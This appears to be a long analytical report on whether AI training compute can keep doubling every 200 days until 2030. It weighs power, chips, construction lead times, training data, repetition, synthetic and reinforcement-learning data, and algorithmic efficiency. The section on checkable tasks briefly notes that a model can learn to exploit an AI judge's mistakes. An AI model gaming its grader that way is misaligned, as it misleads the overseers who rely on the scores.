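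They gave each uncertain input a probability distribution, based on published projections and their own judgment, and ran simulations in which related inputs tended to move together. Fast growth in chip production, for example, usually came with fast growth in power supply. They assumed that a training run would last two to nine months and that one developer could obtain 10% to 40% of the available supply.

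Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to become the first limit, followed by chip production.

| Limit | Supply for one run in 2030 | Largest training run in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
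| Chip production | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip, with its share of the other equipment and cooling, needed about 1,700 watts, so the run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much computation. The researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

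A single campus might not reach 6 gigawatts, so the study also considered linking many sites. It projected that US data center capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, that run would get about 8 gigawatts.

Epoch AI thought developers could afford to build more power plants, since power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips even in 2030. It did not rely on this extra supply, however, because spending more could not remove every delay in getting permits, transformers and transmission lines.

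It expected the number of chips produced to grow 30% to 100% a year. Its central estimate was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million.

### What companies have built since

So far, construction has matched or outpaced the study's projections. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware in November 2026. Cooling and other overhead would bring the total to roughly 1.2 gigawatts, which is already within the lower end of the study's range for a single campus in 2030.

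Total AI power capacity also appears to be ahead of the study's central projection, which rises from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030 and reaches about 8.5 in September 2026. By that month, the 93 purpose-built AI data centers that the IEA tracks had reached 17 gigawatts, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The comparison is loose because the IEA counts sites worldwide and the study covered only the United States.

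The study's range for growth in new computing capacity is 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, based on annual growth of 30% to 100% in the number of chips and 44% in their speed. The measured rate since 2024 is about 2.5-fold, in the upper half of that range. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that about 15 million H100-equivalents had been delivered worldwide by late 2025, and Epoch AI later put the total at 20 million for the end of that year. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about as many chips as the industry had sold by then.

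If training compute doubled every 200 days from Grok 4's level, it would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in spring 2030. The study therefore supports the view that the largest training runs can physically keep up this pace until about then, but it doesn't show the same for the world's total capacity.

Power at individual sites may lag behind. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. At that rate, the largest site would have about 3.6 gigawatts for computing by the second quarter of 2028. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks among those planned for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 gigawatts. A developer that starts in early 2027 could still overtake Fairwater in late 2028, but a 6-gigawatt run in 2030 would probably need several linked sites.

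The pace becomes much harder to sustain after 2030. If compute per watt improves 1.34-fold a year, three more years of doubling every 200 days would raise the power for one run from 6 gigawatts to about 110. US power plants produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. The country added about 25 gigawatts of gas plants a year during its gas boom from 2000 to 2010.

### The lead-time argument

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a piece for Epoch AI that growth would slow before companies reached such physical limits. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because the returns are uncertain and a mistake would be enormously expensive. They are more likely to increase their investment in steps and check the returns after each one. Larger steps take longer to complete, so investors have to wait longer before they can judge whether to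 take the next one.

Edelman and Ho define lead time as the time from planning a project to deploying the model it makes possible. Their table shows what limits a company at each level of investment.

| Main constraint | One company's investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Less than $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
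| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

From these figures they estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. They put OpenAI's stock of compute at more than $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. By simple extrapolation, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

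A simplified model gives similar dates. Suppose a 2.2-fold increase takes one year today and L years more for each tenfold increase since the start. After s tenfold increases, the total time is

years = 2.9 × (s + L × s² / 2)

where 2.9 is the number of years a tenfold increase takes at the original rate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold increases. That takes 5.3 years with L = 0 and about 10 with L = 1, so the cluster arrives in early 2031 or late 2035. The delay is much longer than 1.8 years because it affects every step along the way.

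In this model, spending initially grows 2.2-fold a year. With price-performance improving 49% a year, compute doubles about every 213 days. The doubling time lengthens to about 320 days after a tenfold increase in spending, and to about 370 days when spending reaches a trillion dollars. Edelman and Ho add that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years if companies shifted capacity from other uses to training.

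### How the argument has held up

Developers have built large sites near the fast end of the estimates. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centers can take two years or less to build. Its analysts count from the first visible land clearing or construction, and they normally assume that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. The results can therefore be off by months, and they exclude the time for planning and finance.

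Building in phases has helped at individual sites. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus went from no working capacity in September 2025 to about 410,000 H100-equivalents by January 2026. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects 2028. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, which would typically have taken 1 to 2 years. The whole industry may not be able to build that quickly, especially if many companies need the same transformers and electricians.

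The slowdown in spending that the model predicts has not happened either. Spending has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, compared with the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho assumed. This is partly because both companies can rent capacity that others have already built.

A long lead time delays growth but does not slow it if companies order far enough ahead, so it matters whether investors really wait for results. To stay on the 200-day pace with a two-year lead time, a company must order about 12.5 times as much capacity as it would if delivery were immediate. Turbines take about five years to arrive, so even with steadily improving energy efficiency, a buyer would have to order 130 times as much generating capacity as it needs now. Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion suggest that some companies will order well ahead of their revenue, but no one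 has committed to increases on that scale.

Edelman and Ho list several ways they could be wrong:

- Better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic productivity, could let investors judge returns before deployment.
- Companies could shorten lead times with more money, political support, or permit applications that they file before a project has funding.
- Robots could speed up construction, and AI systems could improve project designs.
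- The effect could be only half as large as they think. They mention 4 months per tenfold increase instead of 8, though their main estimate is a year.
- They may have missed other bottlenecks, such as training enough workers, in which case growth would slow more.

In the simplified model, 4 months per tenfold increase would bring the trillion-dollar cluster forward to 2032, and 8 months would bring it forward to 2034. The evidence so far supports the smaller effect for buildings. It is too early to judge the effect for fabs and turbines, which have the longest lead times, because the industry has only recently used up much of its spare capacity.

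### What the electricity projections imply

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that the world's data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Asianet Newsable reports that AI-optimized sites account for about 75% of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports a total power capacity of 120 gigawatts today and another 120 by the end of the decade.

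Three quarters of the increase is about 390 TWh. AI-focused sites used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, so adding this amount would bring their use to about 540 TWh in 2030, growing 1.29-fold a year. If computing per watt also improves 1.34-fold a year, compute grows about 1.7-fold a year and doubles every 460 days.

With this much electricity, reaching the 200-day pace would require efficiency to improve about 2.7-fold every year. If efficiency instead kept improving at its usual rate, AI data centers would need about 19,000 TWh in 2030, more than half of the world's expected electricity demand. Even if compute performance grew only 2.5 times a year, as it has recently, they would need about 3,400 TWh, six times what the projection implies.

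The IEA's figures probably understate compute growth. By its count, electricity use at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025. With the usual efficiency gains, compute should have doubled, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled. The gap arose partly because some of the chips had no power yet or arrived late in the year, and others went into ordinary data centers. The switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips also raised efficiency unusually fast. If compute outgrew the IEA-based calculation by the same ratio every year, it would grow about 2.6-fold annually until 2030. But chips can't be left without power indefinitely, so part of this gap should close.

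The IEA is also cautious about supply. In the spring version of its projection, it assumed that annual shipments of AI chips would only slightly more than double between 2025 and 2030. It writes that it lowered its outlook because it expects shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment to persist. If manufacturers overcome these shortages sooner, electricity use could be much higher. The 93 sites the agency already tracks should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete. At 70% of full power, they would use about 300 TWh a year, more than half of the projected 2030 total for AI.

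### Permission to build

Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US data center projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Residents often object to higher electricity prices, although the IEA has found no consistent connection between prices and data center growth, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Opposition mainly lengthens lead times and pushes developers elsewhere, so it would slow global data center growth only if it spread to most suitable sites.

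Export controls change who gets the chips more than how many the world makes, as long as other buyers want them. They can slow the growth of China's computing capacity considerably. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's data center in Horinger has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. A US rule from November 2026 also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

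OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, according to its article *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Eleven days is about 5% of a 200-day doubling period, and construction can continue during a pause. A much longer pause would slow capacity growth if it led developers to cancel orders.

A legal ban could end this pace of doubling. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, which would pause advanced AI development in the United States (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). Congress has not passed it. Such a law would stop the largest US training runs from growing, but companies might still buy more chips to run their existing models.

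## Whether there is enough training data

A larger training run needs more data as well as more chips and power. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites figures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, showing that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially.

### Why more compute needs more data

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and its loss measures how far off the predictions are. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a scaling law for this loss. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, write it as

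L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other terms are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. A larger model reduces the first term and more data reduces the second, but neither can reduce E.

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a larger model means less data. The loss is lowest when αA / N^α equals βB / D^β, where A, B, α and β are constants fitted to training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues found that α and β are nearly equal, so the best N and D both grow roughly with the square root of compute. They put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using similar compute and four times as much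 data.

At the 200-day pace, compute grows 3.5-fold a year. The data needed grows with the square root of compute, or almost 1.9-fold a year, and doubles every 400 days. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, needs about 41 trillion tokens. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which Epoch AI considered physically feasible by 2030, needs about 820 trillion.

Newer experiments support the square-root rule. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the best amount of data grows with compute to the power 0.46 for ordinary models and 0.49 for a sparse design, both close to the rule's 0.5.

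### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text the indexed web contains, meaning the pages that search engines cover. In a 2024 revision, they multiplied three quantities (95% intervals in brackets):

- about 250 billion pages in Google's index (100 billion to 1.2 trillion)
- 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, based on Common Crawl (6,100 to 8,200)
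- one token for every 4 bytes (2 to 5)

The central values give about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each input, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens (about 400 trillion words), with an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of pages. They expect the stock to grow by at most 10% a year.

One check on the size of the indexed web is how much text people upload. Based on user statistics from large platforms, people uploaded an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up the years gives about 3,100 trillion tokens. This includes private messages and closed platforms, so it is an upper bound for the indexed web.

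Villalobos and colleagues think that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed, and that training on it repeatedly can be as useful as having three to five times as much. These two adjustments to the stock of text roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens in 2028.

The demand forecast combines two methods with equal weight. One extends the past growth of training datasets, about 2.4-fold a year, and the other applies the 20-token rule to a forecast of training compute. In the median case, a single training run would use the whole effective stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The 2028 run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute doubles every 200 days from Grok 4's level, it will reach that amount in early 2029.

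Developers often train a smaller model on more data than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out about a year earlier, at 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Training compute reaches that level in mid-2027 if it doubles every 200 days.

### Images, video, audio and private text

Because the data requirement doubles every 400 days, doubling the usable stock delays the shortage by 400 days. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, images and video would add about 440 trillion tokens, almost as many as the indexed web contains. That would delay the shortage by about a year. Audio would add another 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

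The figure of 22 tokens per image is a guess based on the most compact ways of encoding images. One existing model used 1,024 tokens per image, but a longer encoding does not add information to the picture. Epoch AI's range for all usable data in 2030 is therefore very wide, from 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The high end assumes, among other things, 100 tokens per image and ten passes over the data. It is also unclear how much learning from video improves a model's writing or reasoning.

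Closed platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using this text would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half, but doing so would seriously violate users' privacy, and no single company has access to all of it. Paying people to write would add little, since ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

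### Do sparse models need more text?

Most frontier developers are thought to use sparse models, also known as mixtures of experts. These contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Training compute therefore depends on the active parameters, those a token passes through. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that such models will exhaust the supply of text much sooner.

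Nesov uses a chart of experimental results from *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025). He reads from it that a compute-optimal model with an eighth of its parameters active needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses all its parameters. With 1/32 active, it needs about six times as many. For the dense model he uses 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta found best for Llama 3, instead of 20. This gives 120 or 240 tokens per active parameter. The table shows what these ratios imply if training compute doubles every 200 days from Grok 4's level.

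| Date | Compute in FLOP | 20 tokens per parameter | 120 tokens | 240 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 100 trillion | 140 trillion |
| May 2027 | 5 × 10^27 | 130 trillion | 320 trillion | 450 trillion |
| Early 2029 | 5 × 10^28 | 410 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| Spring 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | 820 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

When Nesov wrote, the largest datasets developers had disclosed were 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. He thinks a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP might work with 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times, but probably not well.

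Other experiments support the claim that sparse models need more tokens per active parameter. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), sparse models with 10 or 20 million active parameters did worse than dense models at 20 tokens per active parameter. The sparse models with 10 million active parameters did better than dense ones at 400 tokens per active parameter, and those with 20 million did better at 100.

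The size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain. Abnar and colleagues trained with at most 10^21 FLOP, and Nesov applies their ratio to runs millions of times larger. Two other studies disagree about how the ratio changes with compute: *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* by Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), who trained more than 280 models, and a study by Tian and colleagues. The table shows how many times more tokens per active parameter a sparse model needs than a dense one, calculated from their published results.

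| Compute in FLOP | Ludziejewski and colleagues, 1 of 32 experts active | Tian and colleagues, 7.8% of experts active |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 6.5× | 2.4× |
| 10^21 | 4.0× | 2.8× |
| 10^22 | 2.4× | 3.2× |

If these trends continued, the first series would fall to 1 before 10^24 FLOP, and the second would rise to about 7 at 4 × 10^27. Neither extrapolation is reliable, since even the 10^22 row lies beyond the models that the two teams trained to fit their formulas. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, suggests that the ratio would stay about the same in some conditions, because adding experts would mainly change the constants in the scaling law, not the exponents.

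Developers must also decide how sparse to make their models. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments, finds that the best share of active parameters falls as models grow, which would raise the need for data. Hardware limits, however, favor less sparsity. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) found that sparser models always had a lower predicted loss for the same number of FLOP, up to about 98% inactive parameters, the limit of their data. But on 512 chips, their sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per useful operation as their densest, partly because the chips had to exchange more data. With a fixed amount of chip time, a less sparse model did better.

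Even if Nesov's ratio is right, it has a moderate effect on when data runs short, because the data needed grows with the square root of the ratio. Six times as many tokens per active parameter requires 2.4 times as much data, which brings the shortage forward by about 520 days at the 200-day pace. Going from 20 tokens per active parameter to his full 240 brings it forward by about two years.

Sparse models run out of text at a lower level of compute than dense models, but not necessarily at a lower level of ability. Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. Because sparse models need less compute to get the same performance from a given amount of text, extra compute stops being useful sooner.

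### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out how useful repeated data is. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes, or epochs, over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

They describe the value of repetition with a formula for effective data:

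D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15. By the formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique data, 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. The formula overestimates the value of extreme repetition, since some models, such as those trained for 44 passes, got worse during training.

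*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repeated data more directly, by comparing models trained for up to 16 epochs, or passes through the data, with the same models trained on fresh data. The models had 23 to 361 million parameters. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about four to five epochs when models had up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs when they had 300 per parameter.

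These results make Nesov's example look difficult. He says the run would need 1,400 trillion tokens. By the 2023 formula, 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times are worth about 970 trillion fresh ones, and Chai and Xiong's results imply less than 750 trillion. Both teams worked with much smaller dense models, so neither figure is a firm prediction.

A reader of Nesov's article suggested that very large datasets might tolerate fewer repeats, because they already contain many versions of the same ideas. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, the best number of epochs barely changed when the unique data grew along with the model. But when the unique data stayed fixed, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Developers' unique data will also stay fixed once they have used most of the web, and larger models could then gain less and less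 from repetition.

The two teams also disagree about how much extra compute can improve a model trained on a fixed dataset. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss with 20 to 60 times more parameters and epochs than the one-pass rule recommends, which took about 7,000 times the compute. Chai and Xiong's fitted model predicts that loss stops improving after five or six epochs and then gets worse with more compute. They used a single training recipe, and better methods of preventing overfitting might raise that limit.

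Both teams measured loss on ordinary text, so their findings also apply to subjects where no one can check answers automatically. But repetition does not delay the exhaustion dates above, because Villalobos and colleagues already included up to fivefold repetition in their estimate. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing computer code into scarce text could double the effective amount of data, even for tests of natural language.

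### Text written by models

Models can produce almost any amount of text. OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Making this text useful for training is harder. A model trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose the rarer features of human writing, and its own output becomes more uniform. Mixing in human text reduces the problem.

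One way to get better data is to let the model spend more compute on each answer. Epoch AI considered a developer that wants to train a new model with ten times the compute of its current one. It assumed that reasoning step by step makes the current model's output as good as that of a model with ten times the training compute, while making each answer ten times as expensive. The cost then works out as follows:

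- With N parameters, the current model needs about 2N FLOP to write a token, or 20N with the extra reasoning.
- The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, because parameters grow with the square root of compute. Training it takes about 6 × 3.2N, or 19N FLOP per token.

Generating the data therefore takes about as much compute as training on them, which doubles the total compute needed. If compute performance doubles every 200 days, this causes a one-time delay of 200 days, a much smaller setback than running out of data. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative because no one had shown that the method works at the scale of frontier training.

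The evidence is strongest where a program can check the result. A developer can generate many solutions to a programming or mathematics problem and keep only those that pass the check. A program can also check the result of a game. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to generate games as to train the model.

For essays, strategy or scientific judgment, another model has to check the answers. Epoch AI argues that this could work because judging an answer is often easier than producing it, but warns that quality may stop improving if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts every good answer and 5% of the bad ones. If half of the answers are good, 95% of the accepted ones will be good. If only 1% are good, only 17% of the accepted ones will be. An imperfect judge is therefore least useful on the hardest problems, where new training data would help most.

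### Tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training makes successful approaches more likely. The data come from a training environment, which consists of tasks, tools to work on them and a way to score the result. The developer needs good tasks more than text.

If a developer uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP for reinforcement learning with a model that has 500 billion active parameters, it can train on about 125 trillion tokens, because writing a token and learning from it takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter. With 100 attempts per task and 100,000 tokens per attempt, the developer would need roughly 12 million tasks. Longer tasks each use more compute, so the number of tasks would not have to double every 200 days, but someone still has to create them and make sure that the scoring works.

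Nesov doubted in 2025 that this kind of training could replace text, because it might mainly bring out abilities the model already had. He cited an experiment in which 1,000 worked examples were enough to raise a model's performance to about the level reinforcement learning had reached.

He also cited a comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Changing the training algorithm hardly moved this crossover point, and extending training from 150 to 450 steps did not raise it. If the same held for much longer training, the original model would limit what reinforcement learning could achieve.

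Those runs were short, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, which makes a tight limit less likely in areas with checkable answers. The improvement is not conclusive, because developers have also changed the underlying models. The experiments provide even less evidence about work that no program can score, where reinforcement learning depends on human or AI judges and a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

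## How much better algorithms contribute

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much training compute the best method needs to reach it. The name is a little misleading, because many estimates also include gains from better data.

### The early estimates

OpenAI's best-known early estimate is for image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to train newer networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 system. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. The newer networks used fewer operations per image, fewer passes over the images, or both. The factor depends on the baseline, because AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain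 would have been 30-fold.

Ho and colleagues found a much shorter halving time of eight months for language models. They derived it from more than 200 test results on two standard collections of text, using a scaling law in which efficiency grows at a constant rate. The estimated efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold.

This is close to threefold growth a year. If new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year (2.5 × 3) and doubles about every 126 days. At that rate of chip growth, efficiency has to grow only 1.4-fold a year to keep effective compute doubling every 200 days.

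Effective compute can therefore keep doubling every 200 days even once physical compute doubles more slowly. This requires that efficiency really grows this fast and that the two growth rates are independent, and there are reasons to doubt both.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

One way to estimate efficiency gains is to compare the training compute of pairs of models with similar ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this using a single ability scale built from many tests. The results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but the researchers consider the method quite unreliable. Their main approach, a statistical model, gives an estimate of 6-fold a year.

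In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho shows how misleading such pairs of models can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency rose fivefold every month, it would grow 5^12-fold a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

Statistical models use more of the data but need strong assumptions. The model by Ho and colleagues treats all developers at a given date as equally skilled, but a developer with more training data may also have better algorithms, and the two effects are hard to separate. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Parker Whitfill, 2025) points out that the model's fitted benefit from more training data is much smaller than the benefit found in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed. If the fit understates the benefit of data,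 it overstates the contribution of algorithms. Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the model overstates the rate of progress by around a factor of nine, which would make the halving time six years instead of eight months.

Ho, who led the earlier study, calls this criticism potentially devastating. His best guess is still that efficiency grows about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. This estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner, which most other estimates largely miss. Early reasoning models alone brought a roughly 10-fold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

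He also questions such a high rate because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are not that different. The models came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold growth a year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. A comparison of GPT-3 with a newer OpenAI model that used the same training compute suggests growth of 2- to 5-fold a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of algorithmic progress, three from training and one from the cost of running models. The pooled estimate is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

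### Removing improvements one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, examines where the gains come from through experiments on small Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The researchers replaced one modern component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. For most components, such as the method of encoding word order, the older version needed less than twice as much compute.

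The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate results suggests that a modern Transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, but when the researchers combined all the changes, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Including other studies' estimates for sparse models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

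Scale may explain most of the gap. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Removing the Transformer's newer components hardly changed how quickly it improved with scale.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they estimate was a typical compute budget for notable models in 2023, the extrapolated total gain is about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022 contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. By this estimate, efficiency grows about 2.1-fold a year.

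The small gains at small scale are direct measurements, but the 3,360-fold total is much less certain because it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP. The two large changes still make up most of the gain if the difference between the two scaling exponents is 25% larger or smaller. However, researchers have spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs well, and a better-tuned LSTM could narrow the gap.

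If the result holds, growth in efficiency depends on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose developers keep using the same sparse Transformer design and increase training compute 4.1-fold a year. Their models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, but they remain twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Effective compute for the same models therefore doubles every 133 days when compared with LSTMs and every 179 days when compared with ordinary Transformers.

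This weakens the case for simply multiplying 2.5 by 3. Part of the threefold growth may have come from larger training runs, and that part would slow if training runs grew more slowly. In this example, if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, efficiency relative to LSTMs would grow about 37% a year instead of 63%.

### Better models or better data

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested models and data separately. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy question sets.

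Better data alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better recipes alone reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year (1.49 to 1.65), or about 15-fold in total. Here too, the combined gain is much smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is 44-fold.

The 2019 collection contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The 2025 collection contains pages from a much larger crawl that a classifier predicted would improve a model. Large models may benefit less from such strict selection, because they can learn from more text and would have to repeat a small collection many times. Selection also can't improve a fixed stock of text indefinitely.

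The experiment probably undervalues the newer recipes. Many changes to models since 2019 keep large training runs from failing or let them use more chips, and those benefits matter little at 10^19 FLOP. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data or new human-written material.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that documents each improvement, participants try to train a language model to a fixed loss on web text as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Over 82 records, the training time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two minutes by April 2026, a 33-fold speedup.

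Much of the early progress came from adopting known techniques. In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold speedup. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and inventions 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention. It introduced Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training that was later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. About a third of the later records were inventions.

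Progress has been slower since January 2025, by which time participants had largely caught up with published research. Training time has fallen by 57% since then, so speed has doubled about once a year.

In July, METR (2026) estimated the human work behind these records from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's assessment of the code. Each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, so doubling the speed took roughly 1,100 hours. The time needed for each 1% stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, although one would expect improvements to get harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimate also omits work on the research papers that inspired some records, and much of the time contributors spent thinking about ideas, which one of them put at about 500 hours over a year.

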